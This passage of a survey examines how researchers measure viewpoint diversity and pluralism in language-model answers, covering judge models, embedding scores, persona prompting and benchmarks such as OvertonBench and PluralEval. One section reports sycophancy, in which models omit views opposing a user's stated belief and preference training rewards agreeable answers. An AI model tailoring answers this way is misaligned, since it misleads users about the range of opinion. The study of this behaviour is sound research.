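To test the measure, Xu and colleagues had three people rank five models' answers to 100 questions. The three people's rankings agreed closely, with correlations from 0.84 to 0.91. Xu and colleagues then compared these rankings with those from several automatic measures.

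| Measure | Rank correlation with people |
|---|---|
| P.D. with GPT-2 | 0.825 |
| P.D. with Qwen2 0.5B | 0.820 |
| P.D. with Phi-3 mini | 0.733 |
| GPT-4o with a structured scoring prompt | 0.706 |
| GPT-4o giving a score from 1 to 5 | 0.692 |
| BLEU (word overlap) | 0.667 |
| GPT-4o counting the perspectives | 0.398 |

GPT-2, a small 2019 model far less capable than GPT-4o, gave the best result. Plain word overlap also did much better than counting perspectives. GPT-4o may have counted badly, which would fit PERSPECTRA's finding that models often miscount the opinions in a passage. Or people's rankings may have depended on how much relevant material an answer contained, which perplexity and word overlap can both detect without identifying any perspective.

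The results for 12 models support the second explanation. Ranking them by P.D. or by average answer length gives almost the same order, with a rank correlation of 0.97 (calculated from the published averages, using the scores from Qwen2 0.5B). GPT-4o averaged 434 tokens and came first, while Qwen2 0.5B averaged 72 and came last. Some correlation is expected, since longer answers have room for more perspectives. But when Xu and colleagues asked models for answers of a set length, GPT-4o's lead over GPT-4o mini and Claude 3.5 Sonnet narrowed. They attribute much of its lead to its longer answers.

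Perplexity can also fail to distinguish opposing views that share vocabulary. "Shops would not lose customers who drive" makes most of the words in "shops would lose customers who drive" easier to predict, so an answer that rejects the trade perspective could get credit for expressing it. The reference answers can also overlap. Two of the three reference answers for the birth order question state that birth order has no meaningful effect on broad personality traits. One covers all five standard traits and the other covers four, so making this point once should improve an answer's score on both.

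P.D. measures only a kind of coverage. It has no threshold for counting a perspective as present, and it does not directly penalize invented views.

### OvertonBench's automated judge

Poole-Dayan and colleagues used a judge model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, to predict how a particular person would rate an answer. The judge received the person's written opinion and their ratings of the other seven models' answers to the same question, then predicted the missing rating on a scale from 1 to 5. The researchers repeated this three times for every rating on the 15 political questions and used the rounded average. The rest of the calculation was the same as in the human study.

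Gemini's average error was 0.66 points. Averaging the person's seven other ratings, without reading anything, gave an error of 0.70. Copying the person's rating of the other answer with the most similar embedding gave an error of 0.72. Gemini's 0.04-point advantage over the simple average is small but probably real, because the margins of error are about 0.01.

The researchers' pilot suggests why the advantage is so small. They tried different inputs on 250 ratings:

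| Input to Gemini 2.5 Pro | Average error |
|---|---|
| Age, sex, ethnicity and party only | 1.38 |
| The person's written opinion only | 1.05 |
| The person's other ratings only | 0.59 |
| Written opinion and other ratings | 0.64 |

When the judge predicts a person's ratings from their written opinion alone, its error exceeds one point on a five-point scale. This task is the closest to detecting whether an answer contains a perspective. GPT-4.1 nano, a much weaker model, had a lower error (0.94) when given only the person's demographics. Most of the judge's accuracy therefore comes from the person's other ratings, which show how generous they are and which answers they liked. Adding the written opinion to those ratings made the error slightly larger, though the 0.05 difference could be chance in so small a sample.

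Because the judge relies on other ratings, it can score a new model on a question only after people have rated several answers to that question.

#### What the correlation of 0.88 measures

The paper's abstract reports a rank correlation of 0.88 between the judge's scores and people's. To get this figure, the researchers replaced one model's human ratings with Gemini's predictions, kept the human ratings for the other seven models, recalculated all eight scores, and compared the new ranking with the original. They repeated this for each model and averaged the eight correlations.

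The paper also lists the score that each model received from people and from the judge:

| Model | Score from people | Score from judge | Rank from people | Rank from judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 0.358 | 0.299 | 1 | 2 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 0.309 | 0.262 | 2 | 4 |
| Llama 3.3-70B | 0.289 | 0.226 | 3 | 6 |
| Gemma 3-27B | 0.282 | 0.292 | 4 | 3 |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.268 | 0.197 | 5 | 8 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0.261 | 0.254 | 6 | 5 |
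| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.226 | 0.329 | 7 | 1 |
| DeepSeek V3 | 0.219 | 0.224 | 8 | 7 |

The following figures are calculated from this table and are not results from the paper. The squared differences between the two columns of ranks add up to 62, so the rank correlation is 1 − (6 × 62)/(8 × 63) = 0.26. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which people ranked seventh and the judge ranked first, accounts for 36 of the 62. The correlation among the other seven models is 0.68.

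Replacing one score at a time in the table gives an average correlation of 0.88 or 0.90, depending on how a tie is broken, which is close to the published figure. A correlation of 0.88 is only slightly better than chance. If the judge put the replaced model in a random position, the correlation would still average 0.84, because the other seven models stay in order.

Two other published figures have the same weakness. The paper reports that the judge and people agreed in over 92% of cases on whether a model was above or below average. The same reconstruction gives 59 matches out of 64 (92.2%), but only five out of eight for the models whose ratings were replaced. The paper also reports an average error of about 0.01 in the models' estimated effects on coverage. For the replaced models alone, the judge-based and human scores differ by an average of 0.046, a third of the range of human scores.

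The human ranking is uncertain too. Only o4-mini and DeepSeek V3 differed significantly from the average on these questions, so a second survey could produce a different order. The published test gives little reason to trust the judge's rankings, but a correlation of 0.26 calculated from eight models is too imprecise to prove that the judge is useless.

The coverage threshold of 4 may explain part of the problem. If a viewpoint group contains only one person, who rated an answer 4, and the judge predicts 3, that ordinary error changes the group from covered to uncovered. Such errors would matter less if they cancelled out, but Poole-Dayan and colleagues found that the judge systematically overrated Claude.

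They recommend that developers use the judge as a first filter, keeping its four to six top-rated versions of a model and having people rate only those. The judge's top four included three of people's top four, and its top six included five of their top six. Random selection would average two of the top four and 4.5 of the top six. The filter helps somewhat, but here it would have kept Claude at every stage, and keeping only four models would have dropped Llama 3.3, which people ranked third.

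#### Scores for newer models

The researchers also used the judge to score three 2025 models that were not in the human study. Grok-4 got 0.348, GPT-5.1 got 0.327 and Gemini 3 Pro got 0.188. The paper ranks them second, third and last in a list that includes the original eight models.

The ranking combines human scores for the original eight models with the judge's scores for those added later. On the original eight, the judge's errors ranged from 0.071 too low to 0.103 too high. If it overrated GPT-5.1 as much as it overrated Claude, GPT-5.1's corrected score would be about 0.22, near the bottom of the list. Grok-4's score could fall to about 0.25. The judge gave Gemini 3 Pro a low score, so there is no sign that it favoured a model from its own family.

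### Judges that decide whether two claims match

A judge model can also compare claims, which is a more direct task. *DOCKET* (Spangher, Peale and colleagues, 2026) collected public comments on rules proposed by US federal agencies and used 558 of these rulemakings to test language models. Each model read a proposed rule and wrote comments on it. Software then extracted individual claims from the models' and people's comments, and GPT-4o-mini judged whether pairs of claims made the same point.

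With a basic prompt, 18% to 30% of a model's claims matched a human claim (validity), and 27% to 40% of the human claims matched one of the model's (coverage). Spangher and colleagues then had each model write as seven types of commenter, such as an industry representative or an advocacy group, and pooled the results. GPT-5's coverage rose from 37.8% to 60.4%, while its validity rose only from 18.1% to 20.3%. They attribute the gains in coverage mostly to the number of claims, since most models wrote three to six times as many this way. Someone measuring only coverage would have concluded that the models had become much better at representing the public.

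The scores also depend heavily on what counts as a match. Between 21% and 33% of the models' claims agreed with or opposed a point that a person had made. Another 55% to 63% were on the same topic as a human claim but made a different point. A judge that accepted a shared topic as a match would therefore credit 83% to 92% of the claims. For the car ban, such a judge might match "the city should publish its air quality data" with the clean air perspective.

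To check GPT-4o-mini's decisions, the researchers labelled 52 pairs of claims by hand without seeing its labels. They agreed with it on 87% of the pairs, with a kappa of 0.80, which is high for this kind of task. Because the sample is small, the 95% confidence interval for agreement runs from about 75% to 93%. The label "opposing" was the least stable. Other judge models ranked the tested models differently, so the comparison between models depends on the choice of judge, even though GPT-4o-mini agreed well with people on individual pairs.

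Agreement between judge models is weaker evidence than agreement with people. Besides P.D., Xu and colleagues tested whether judge models can tell if an answer acknowledges that a question is debatable. Llama 3 8B and Gemma 2 9B agreed with each other on 99% of answers, and Llama 3 8B agreed with people on 77%. But Llama 3 8B scored only 0.52 on a measure of how well it separated answers that acknowledged the debate from those that didn't, where 0.5 is chance. Most of the answers did acknowledge the debate, so a judge that labeled nearly every answer that way could often agree with people without detecting much.

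*Framing the Narrative* (2026) compared people and judge models on a related task, rating which side of neutral an answer falls on. For 200 answers, the median rating from three people and the median from a panel of judge models fell on the same side 80.5% of the time. The models agreed with one another about as well as people did, with an average correlation of 0.79 among models and 0.77 among people. This is encouraging for detecting stance, but an answer's overall stance doesn't show which perspectives it contains.

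### Minority views

An overall accuracy figure can hide poor performance on uncommon perspectives. Suppose 10% of the claims express minority views, and a judge is right about only half of those, no better than a coin toss, but 91% of the rest. Its overall accuracy is still 87%. A random sample of 52 pairs would include only about five with minority views, too few to reveal the problem.

Poole-Dayan and colleagues tested whether their judge was less accurate for some groups of people. They found no significant differences by sex or ethnicity and a small one by political party. These tests don't compare common viewpoints with rare ones, and people with an unusual view of a question can come from any demographic group.

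In Spangher and colleagues' data, most models agreed least with labour unions. The researchers measured agreement by dividing the number of "same" labels by the total number of "same" and "opposing" labels, so the result depends on the judge distinguishing the two. They report that the gap remains after controlling for the choice of judge, which makes a simple judging error less likely. But all the judges could still share an error, such as failing to recognise an argument that rarely appears in their training text.

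A direct test would require more human labels for rare views. If a judge's true accuracy is about 87%, estimating it to within ten percentage points takes roughly 45 pairs. For views that make up 10% of the data, a random sample would need about 450 pairs to include that many, so selecting rare views deliberately would require fewer labels. People who hold those views should do some of the labelling, because an annotator who has never met an argument may overlook it for the same reason the judge might.

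## What do embedding-based diversity scores measure?

A researcher without a reference set can still measure viewpoint diversity by embedding a set of texts and calculating how far apart the vectors are. The calculation takes little compute and works equally well on the opinions in one answer and on many answers from one model. It measures how much the texts differ in meaning, not how much their writers disagree.

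### Five scores

All the scores start from the cosine similarity of two texts. The distance between texts *i* and *j* is *d*ᵢⱼ = 1 − cos(*x*ᵢ, *x*ⱼ), where *x*ᵢ and *x*ⱼ are their embeddings. The distance is 0 for identical texts and 1 for unrelated texts, which here means texts whose embeddings are at right angles.

**Mean pairwise distance** is the average over all pairs in a set of *n* texts:

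*D* = 2/(*n*(*n* − 1)) × Σ *d*ᵢⱼ, summed over pairs with *i* < *j*.

Published values aren't always comparable. Slocum, Parker-Sartori and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment*, divide by *n*² and include each text's zero distance to itself. For the 16 answers they collect per prompt, their score is 15/16 of the value from the formula above.

**Nearest-neighbour distance** is the average distance from each text to the one most like it:

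*D*ₙₙ = (1/*n*) × Σ min *d*ᵢⱼ, with the minimum taken over all *j* ≠ *i*.

*Anchorless Diversification for Parallel LLM Ideation* (Ibrahim, Azad and Baten, 2026) uses it to detect local redundancy, because a text with a close copy in the set contributes almost nothing.

**Cluster count** is the number of groups left after a clustering method has merged similar texts.

**Cluster entropy** also takes the sizes of the groups into account. If a share π*ₖ* of the texts falls in group *k*, and there are *K* groups available, then

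*H* = −(1/log *K*) × Σ π*ₖ* log π*ₖ*.

The result is 0 if one group contains everything and 1 if all groups are the same size. Ten opinions divided evenly among five groups score 1, while ten divided 6, 1, 1, 1, 1 score 0.76, although both sets have a cluster count of five. Ibrahim and colleagues keep *K* fixed for each prompt, so a method that leaves some groups empty gets a lower score.

**The Vendi score** needs no clusters. It takes the *n* × *n* matrix of similarities between the texts, divides it by *n*, and finds the eigenvalues λᵢ. These add up to 1 and show how the set divides among independent directions of variation. The score is the exponential of their entropy:

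*V* = exp(−Σ λᵢ log λᵢ).

It is 1 for *n* identical texts and *n* for *n* unrelated ones, so researchers read it as an effective number of distinct texts.

### Two sets that the scores rank differently

Set 1 contains two identical texts and one unrelated text. Set 2 contains three texts, each with a similarity of 0.5 to the other two.

| Score | Set 1 | Set 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Mean pairwise distance | 0.67 | 0.50 |
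| Nearest-neighbour distance | 0.33 | 0.50 |
| Cluster count (threshold 0.65) | 2 | 3 |
| Cluster entropy (*K* = 3) | 0.58 | 1.00 |
| Vendi score | 1.89 | 2.38 |

The distances in Set 1 are 0, 1 and 1, which average 0.67. In Set 2 they are all 0.5. The Vendi score is the exponential of the entropy of the eigenvalues, which are 2/3, 1/3 and 0 in Set 1, and 2/3, 1/6 and 1/6 in Set 2. This gives scores of 1.89 for Set 1 and 2.38 for Set 2.

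Set 1 scores higher on mean distance because its two large gaps outweigh its duplicate. Set 2, which has no duplicate, scores higher on the other four measures. If the texts were opinions about the car ban, Set 1 would contain one opinion stated twice and a very different one, while Set 2 would contain three related but distinct opinions. Most readers would probably find more perspectives in Set 2. But at a threshold of 0.45 instead of 0.65, all of Set 2 would merge into one cluster, and Set 1 would score higher on cluster count and entropy.

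Mean distance also levels off as the number of perspectives grows. In a large set divided equally among *k* unrelated groups of identical texts, it is about 1 − 1/*k*. Going from two perspectives to four raises it from 0.50 to 0.75, but going from ten to twenty raises it only from 0.90 to 0.95. The Vendi score doubles both times. In Stirling's terms, mean distance mainly measures disparity, cluster count measures variety, and entropy measures both variety and balance. The Vendi score combines all three, so a change in the score doesn't show which one changed.

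An effective number of texts, such as the Vendi score, can differ greatly from the number of perspectives. Twenty opinions on one question, each with a similarity of 0.4 to every other, have a Vendi score of 10.6, even if a person would call all twenty distinct. Real opinions have similarities of about this size. From DeepSeek's 20 plain answers to a question, Yao extracted 328 opinions on average, which formed 114 clusters and had a Vendi score of 26. Because these numbers differ so much for the same texts, each is useful only for comparison with numbers of the same kind.

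### Why closeness is not agreement

"A ban would help shops in the centre" and "A ban would hurt shops in the centre" share seven of their eight words. If a vector counts words, their similarity is 7/8, or 0.88. "Traders will do better once the cars are gone" takes the same side as the first sentence but shares only the word "the" with it, for a similarity of 0.12. Modern embedding models place these two sentences much closer together, because words that appear in similar contexts, such as "traders" and "shops", get similar vectors. But "help" and "hurt" also appear in similar contexts, so the opposing sentences can still end up close together.

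In a simplified model, an embedding has one part for topic and one for stance, and stance accounts for a share *w* of the vector's squared length. Two texts on the same topic with opposite stances then have a similarity of (1 − *w*) − *w* = 1 − 2*w*, while two texts with the same stance on unrelated topics have a similarity of *w*. If *w* is 0.1, the distance (1 minus similarity) is 0.2 for the first pair and 0.9 for the second. The first pair is closer whenever *w* is below one third.

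Under these assumptions, two residents who both want the ban, one for clean air and the other for street space, would score as far more diverse than two who disagree about whether it would ruin the shops. Real embeddings don't divide this neatly, and clean air and street space are somewhat related topics, but an error in this direction is still plausible. When Bar-Haim and colleagues matched arguments to key points, many errors involved pairs that shared most of their words but made different main points.

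Distance is still relevant to perspectives, because people with different reasons usually talk about different things. An embedding score can therefore detect that an answer discusses air quality, trade and disability, but it is much less reliable for detecting whether the answer gives both sides of any of them. If Answer B gained a seventh line saying that a ban would bring shops more customers, that line could easily fall into the trade cluster, and the cluster count would stay the same.

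### Counting contradictions

An alternative is to count how often the texts in a set contradict one another. An entailment model can classify every pair, and the score is the share of pairs it labels as contradictions. This distinguishes a sentence that says "help" from one that says "hurt", even if they share most of their words.

Counting contradictions can miss differences between reasons, because most reasons are compatible. For example, exhaust fumes can harm people who live in the centre while shops depend on customers who drive. If the five perspectives in the residents' survey included only reasons, few or none of the ten pairs would contradict. If they also included stances, the two in favour would contradict the two against, giving four contradictory pairs out of ten before counting the mixed view. Repetition can also raise the score. If five residents say "ban cars" and five say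 "keep cars", 25 of the 45 pairs contradict, which is the highest possible share for ten people who each answer yes or no, even though their answers contain only two stances and no reasons.

Slocum and colleagues use a related score from a judge model, which they call logical disagreement. GPT-4o-mini rates the logical agreement between two answers to the same prompt from 1 to 5, and the score is 5 minus that rating. The judge's prompt describes the lowest rating as "completely divergent approaches or ideas", so two compatible answers that take different approaches could count as disagreeing. To isolate contradiction, the judge would have to decide whether both answers can be true at once. Contradiction scores detect opposing claims and distance scores detect changes of subject, so they are most informative together.

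### What raises the distance between opinions?

Yao extracted the opinions from responses before embedding them. This matters most for group discussions, where 40.5% of responses contained phrases such as "I agree with your point", compared with 1.5% of single answers. Embedding whole responses would have mixed these phrases with the opinions.

The study varied how much description the model received of its character and how it interacted, two things that developers often change together. The five levels of description ranged from no character to a profile with a biography of about 150 words, and each level above occupation added detail to the previous one. The model gave single answers, answered follow-up questions over three rounds, or joined a discussion among five characters. The table shows mean pairwise distance for single answers.

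| Description of the character | DeepSeek | GPT-5.4-mini | Gemini | Kimi | Llama | Grok | Qwen |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.598 | 0.577 | 0.629 | 0.623 | 0.535 | 0.626 | 0.607 |
| Occupation | 0.666 | 0.610 | 0.713 | 0.708 | 0.576 | 0.654 | 0.683 |
| Adds name, age, race, gender and place | 0.685 | 0.580 | 0.694 | 0.683 | 0.595 | 0.651 | 0.676 |
| Adds education, income, religion and politics | 0.676 | 0.589 | 0.701 | 0.686 | 0.597 | 0.658 | 0.681 |
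| Adds a biography | 0.702 | 0.597 | 0.722 | 0.705 | 0.616 | 0.665 | 0.695 |

A single sentence giving the model an occupation, such as "You are an elementary school teacher", increased the distance on every model. Adding basic personal details reduced it on GPT-5.4-mini, Gemini and Kimi. The biography increased the distance compared with the level before it, but on six of the seven models, going from no character to an occupation increased it more than all the later additions combined. Yao suggests that extra details may push a model towards stereotypes or make it too concerned with consistency.

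Simpler alternatives raised the distance much less than assigning an occupation, which raised it by 0.028 to 0.085. Asking the model to "consider diverse perspectives" raised it by 0.001 to 0.015. Raising the temperature, which controls how randomly a model picks its words, from 0.7 to 1.0 added at most 0.004. Assigning personality traits, such as "analytical" or "creative", achieved about 37% of the gain from an occupation.

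Ibrahim and colleagues got a larger effect from an instruction alone. They asked GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Pro for stories, slogans and unusual uses of everyday objects, and told them to make each response stand out from others that might be generated for the same task. Mean distance rose by 0.04 to 0.06. Their instruction refers to the other responses, whereas a model could satisfy Yao's by mentioning several views in every answer. The tasks also differ, since slogans can vary more than opinions on a set question. The results are therefore compatible, but neither supports a general rule about diversity instructions.

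#### Distance and cluster count give different answers

Going from no character to a full biography raised mean distance by similar amounts in all three forms of interaction: 13.6% for single answers, 11.5% for follow-up questions and 11.9% for group discussions. The increase in cluster counts, corrected for the number of opinions, varied much more. It was 46% for single answers, 82% for follow-up questions, where each character can elaborate alone, and only 15% for group discussions, where the characters talk to one another.

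Yao attributes the small gain in group discussions to convergence, because characters who can read one another's contributions settle on a shared account. When discussing why some men are uncomfortable with assertive women, for example, the group drifted towards a common explanation involving childhood, the media and education. Mean distance may not reveal this convergence, since the average distance between opinions can be nearly the same whether they form a few widely separated groups or many.

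#### Diversity between methods

To compare the opinions from two methods, *A* and *B*, Yao measures how much the Vendi score increases when they are combined:

β = *V*(*A* ∪ *B*) − *w*ₐ*V*(*A*) − *w*ᵦ*V*(*B*),

where *w*ₐ and *w*ᵦ are each method's share of the opinions. Suppose each method produces two unrelated opinions, so each has a Vendi score of 2. If both methods produce the same two, the combined score is also 2 and β is 0. If all four opinions are unrelated, the combined score is 4 and β is 2.

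A second measure is the share of one method's clusters that have no close match in the other's. This share averaged 79% between follow-up questions and group discussions with the same five characters. Random samples from a single method also differ, so Yao split DeepSeek's plain answers in half at random and found that 29% of clusters had no match in the other half. Subtracting this 29% from the 79% gives the earlier figure of about half, which supports the paper's advice to combine methods.

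That correction may be too small. The plain answers are closer together than the characters' answers, so two halves of them should match unusually well. Yao also randomly divided the 20 characters with biographies, all of which gave single answers, into four groups of five. Although the groups used the same method, 59% to 82% of clusters had no match between them. This isn't a fair baseline either, because each group had fewer opinions, which makes matches rarer. A better baseline would compare two halves of the opinions from each method that uses characters. Combining methods may still be worthwhile, but the true difference between them could be well below 50%.

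#### Telling characters to disagree

Yao ran an experiment that bears directly on the problem of topic and stance. Five characters, all played by DeepSeek-V4-Flash, discussed each of the 100 questions. The first round was the same every time. For the next two rounds, the characters received either a neutral instruction or one to seek agreement, bring out disagreement, or broaden the range of viewpoints.

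| Instruction | Opinions per question | Mean distance | Clusters, corrected for volume |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 71.7 | 0.723 | 57.3 |
| Seek agreement | 94.6 | 0.690 | 45.9 |
| Bring out disagreement | 120.4 | 0.716 | 56.9 |
| Broaden the range | 79.6 | 0.680 | 57.1 |

The instruction to disagree produced 68% more opinions than the neutral one, but the embedding distance between them was slightly smaller. Yao concludes that generating more opinions does not make them more diverse, and suggests that a rebuttal stays on the topic of the point it rebuts.

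That explanation could also mean that the score failed to detect a difference in viewpoint. If one character says that a ban would help shops and another replies that it would hurt them, the discussion has gained a perspective. But an embedding that mostly reflects topic would place the two opinions close together, and the average distance could fall. Yao reports no separate count of contradictions, so the experiment can't show whether the characters didn't disagree or the score missed their disagreement. Having people label a sample of opinion pairs from the neutral and disagreeing discussions would help show which happened.

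The gain from occupations may also reflect differences in subject matter rather than opinion. A teacher may discuss classrooms and a nurse hospital wards without taking different positions. In one of Yao's examples, a teacher with a full biography observes that girls who speak up in class get called bossy. This is a new observation, but its distance from the plain model's opinions partly reflects the classroom setting. Yao acknowledges that distance can reflect framing and supporting detail as well as different opinions.

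### Do people agree with the distances?

Yao asked 27 annotators to compare matched pairs of answers, one written by a character described only by occupation and the other by the same character described in more detail. The annotators didn't know which was which and chose the answer with the broader range of substantively different viewpoints. Yao told them to ignore biographical detail unless it made a new point.

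When the longer description contained only basic personal details, judges preferred the occupation-only answer in 38.1% of 84 judgments and the more detailed character's answer in 28.6%. In nearly all the others, they found the two about the same. When the longer description was a full biography, they preferred the occupation-only answer in 44.0% of judgments and the more detailed character's answer in 27.4%. Neither difference was statistically significant. The biography result leans the opposite way from mean distance, which was higher with a biography on five of the seven models.

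The comparison has several weaknesses. People read individual answers, while the distances describe opinions pooled from 20 characters, and a set can be diverse even if each answer in it is narrow. Two annotators agreed on only 52.4% of the pairs in the first comparison. When they preferred one answer, they chose the longer one 58.9% of the time, although the researchers had kept the lengths within 30 words of each other. Yao presents the study as limited support for one finding and explicitly says it does not validate the distance score.

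### Why agreement between embedding models isn't enough

Yao recalculated the distances for the opinions from DeepSeek and Gemini with two other embedding models, BGE-M3 and Qwen3-Embedding-8B. The new rankings of the experimental conditions had correlations of 0.88 to 0.96 with the original ones, but only 0.67 to 0.78 when compared question by question. The ranking of methods is therefore fairly stable when averaged over 100 questions, but results for a single question depend more on the embedding model.

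The remaining disagreements can also affect close comparisons. Conditions swapped ranks only when their mean distances differed by less than 0.02, but some differences between levels of description are that small. On Gemini, for example, the mean distance dropped by 0.019 when basic personal details were added.

Even perfect agreement among embedding models would show only that they measure the same thing. In the simplified model of topic and stance, suppose three embeddings give stance a share of 0.05, 0.10 and 0.15. The distance between opponents on one topic is then 0.10, 0.20 and 0.30, and the distance between allies on unrelated topics is 0.95, 0.90 and 0.85. All three embeddings rank the allies as more diverse than the opponents, so their rankings match exactly even though they all understate the disagreement in the same way.

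Testing validity requires sets of texts whose diversity is known independently of the score. Tevet and Berant did this in *Evaluating the Evaluation of Diversity in Natural Language Generation*, which separated content diversity from form diversity. They had crowdworkers write sets of texts with either high or low content diversity, then checked how well people and automatic measures could distinguish the two kinds of set. People did substantially better. The same design would work for stance. Both sets would cover the same topics, but the texts in one would all take the same side while those in the other would be divided between both sides. The test would be whether the divided set scores higher.

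### When worse text looks more diverse

A diversity score can also rise because the text is becoming incoherent. Slocum and colleagues found evidence of this while trying to restore the variety that models lose when developers train them on human preferences.

They trace part of this loss to the mathematics of the training. Suppose a share *p* of raters prefers answer *y* to answer *y*′. Standard methods give the answers rewards that reproduce this share, then train the model to earn a high reward while penalising it for moving away from the original model. If β is the strength of the penalty and the original model found both answers equally likely, the trained model ideally produces *y* and *y*′ in the ratio

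(*p*/(1 − *p*))^(1/β).

With 80% of raters preferring *y* and β = 0.1, a typical value, the ratio is 4¹⁰, or about a million to one, so a view held by a fifth of the raters almost vanishes. The paper's method, Soft Preference Learning, adds a separate setting, α, for how varied the outputs should be, and the exponent becomes 1/α. At α = 1 the ratio is 4 to 1, the same as among the raters. In practice the paper uses lower values to protect quality. At α = 0.2, which it uses for its sample answers, the ideal ratio is still about a thousand to one.

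To compare Soft Preference Learning with a standard method at increasingly high temperatures, researchers trained versions of a small model, Mistral 7B, and collected 16 answers to each of 500 prompts. Two scores used embedding distance. For four others, GPT-4o-mini rated the answers' logical disagreement and the diversity of their content, surface form and perspectives.

Embedding distance kept rising with temperature, even as the standard model's answers filled with code fragments and strings of unrelated words. Judges often rated such low-quality text as less diverse in perspective, content and form. This makes sense if a garbled answer contains no recognisable viewpoint but its vector still lies far from the others. It also explains why modest increases in temperature had so little effect in Yao's study, while much higher temperatures can produce large distances.

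The judge's lower ratings suit text that has lost all meaning, but a judge that marks down poor writing might also miss a real perspective from someone who writes badly. Slocum and colleagues didn't compare these ratings with human ratings. The same judge's ratings of logical disagreement kept rising with temperature, just as embedding distance did, so using a judge doesn't by itself prevent the problem.

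Measuring stance directly can also count incoherent answers as diverse opinions. In another experiment, the models responded to 60 statements from a political questionnaire 32 times each, and GPT-4o-mini rated every answer on a scale from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree". Soft Preference Learning and the standard method at high temperature both produced more varied stances than the standard method at its normal temperature. But one high-temperature answer, about whether class divides people more than nationality, became incoherent partway through, and GPT-4o-mini still labelled it "strongly agree".

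For this reason, studies of diversity usually report quality too. Ibrahim and colleagues found that telling models to stand out increased distance and also raised automatic quality scores by 0.25 to 0.38 standard deviations, so the extra spread probably wasn't noise. The quality scores measure how creative stories and object uses are and how little slogans rely on stock phrases, so they would not detect opinions that nobody holds.

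## What do models leave out of what people write?

To see whether a model expresses the views people hold, researchers have to compare its output with human writing. Three papers from 2026 do this with Reddit threads, book reviews and short creative texts. Each uses a different unit of comparison: a cluster of opinions, a typical combination of topics, or one person's response.

### Opinions from Reddit threads

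*Evaluating Language Model Pluralism through In-the-wild Crowd Discussions* (Mundada, Surana and colleagues, 2026) presents the PluralEval benchmark and WildSCOPE, a dataset of about 1,200 Reddit threads. The threads come from AskPolitics, AskEconomics and "Am I the Asshole?" (AITA), a forum where people describe a personal conflict and ask whether they behaved badly.

For each thread, software splits the comments into atomic opinions, clusters them and summarises each cluster. The summaries form the reference set. The tested model then lists a fixed number of opinions in one reply to a prompt such as "please give me 10 potential opinions for situation X". A judge model decides which summaries the reply entails, and these decisions determine the coverage and validity scores.

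Asking for ten opinions tests what a model can list, which may be more than it would include in an ordinary answer. In the paper's public peer reviews, one reviewer objected that people normally get a single response and that coverage should be measured in that response. Mundada and colleagues replied that their request imitates a user who deliberately asks what a crowd might think, and they left ordinary answers to future work. A model could do well on PluralEval and still give only one side when a resident asks whether the city should ban cars. The format also suits Answer B, which has six short lines, much better than Answer A.

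The reference set also differs from OvertonBench's. Wu and Bodhwani point out that OvertonBench depends on people's explicit judgments of the answers, while PluralEval takes its claims from an existing discussion. Another reviewer noted that Reddit's users are disproportionately male. Mundada and colleagues agreed to describe their results as specific to the platform.

### When the user states a belief

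The main finding is that models covered fewer of the crowd's viewpoints when the user revealed an opinion in the prompt, and the views they dropped were mostly the ones opposing the user's. Mundada and colleagues attribute this to sycophancy, a model's tendency to tell users what they want to hear. For this test they kept only threads with enough contradictory opinions, since a model can't omit opposing views that don't exist. The result therefore applies to contentious threads and may be weaker elsewhere.

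*From Sycophantic Consensus to Pluralistic Repair* (2026) explains why an average can hide this problem. Suppose half the residents tell a chatbot that they support the car ban, half say they oppose it, and each gets only the case for their own side. The pooled answers contain both cases equally, even though no resident has seen the opposing one. The model's marginal distribution, which averages over users, is pluralistic, but each conditional distribution, which depends on what the user has said, is one-sided. A test can't detect this difference if its prompts never include a belief. The paper also cites evidence that human raters, and the preference models trained on their ratings, sometimes rate well-written agreement above correct disagreement. Training on such ratings would make sycophancy more likely.

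PluralEval also tests whether models can identify which opinions are popular. Each opinion gets the vote score of the comment it came from, and a cluster's popularity is the sum of its opinions' scores. In one task, the model ranks the clusters from most to least popular. In another, it is given the most popular cluster and a randomly chosen less popular one, and picks the one with more votes. The average gap between the two was 64.7 votes on AskEconomics, 101.2 on AITA and 144.3 on AskPolitics.

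After a reviewer worried that some pairs might differ by only a vote or so, Mundada and colleagues ran a further test on AITA, using random pairs at least ten votes apart. GPT-4.1 chose correctly 77.4% of the time when the prompt was neutral and 71.2% when it included a belief. Guessing would be correct 50% of the time, so stating a belief removed nearly a quarter of the model's advantage over chance.

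Vote scores are a rough guide to how many people hold an opinion. If a comment with 300 votes makes a main argument and a passing remark, both get a score of 300, although many voters may have ignored the remark. Some of the models' apparent errors may therefore come from inaccurate vote scores. But this would lower accuracy both with and without a stated belief, so it doesn't easily explain the drop in accuracy between the two conditions.

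### What the reviewers asked PluralEval to prove

The reviewers recommended the paper but wanted evidence that a higher score corresponds to what people perceive as greater pluralism. Mundada and colleagues replied that precision and recall are standard measures, and that the new part of their method is building the reference set automatically. They had tested that part with annotators, who preferred the method's clusters to those of a leading alternative 65.5% of the time. They argued that testing perceived pluralism directly would require annotators to know every viewpoint in the crowd.

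That last argument is weaker than it looks, because OvertonBench avoided the difficulty by asking each participant only about their own view. A similar study could ask Reddit commenters whether they find their opinions in a model's list. Their ratings would reflect approval and tone as well as coverage, but they would still be a useful check. The annotators' preference shows that the clusters are better than another method's, but not how many of the clusters restate one another.

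The reviewers also asked how reliable the matching is, given the known weaknesses of entailment scoring. Mundada and colleagues responded by having two annotators check 100 of the judge's decisions. The judge agreed with the annotators 80% of the time, and most of its errors were too lenient, accepting opinions that were on the same topic but made subtly different points.

A judge can agree with people on 80% of pairs and still have a high rate of false matches. The sample was balanced between the two classes, which may mean that the judge had accepted 50 pairs and rejected 50. If so, and if the judge was too lenient in 15 of the 20 disagreements, people would have rejected 15 of its 50 matches, or 30%. Measured coverage could then be well above true coverage.

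Mundada and colleagues argue that comparisons between models are unaffected because the judge is lenient with all of them. This holds only if every model benefits equally, but a model that writes vague opinions close to the topic would gain more than one that makes precise points. Leniency might also hide part of the effect of stating a belief, because the judge could credit a model with an opposing view when the model had only mentioned the same subject.

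### Book reviews and the human baseline

If 100 model-written reviews of a book contain half of the perspectives in a reference set, that figure is hard to interpret without knowing how many of them another 100 human reviews would contain, since any finite sample leaves something out. PluralEval doesn't make this comparison, but *Evaluating Pluralism in LLMs through Latent Perspectives*, by Laura Majer, Jan Šnajder and Martin Tutek, does.

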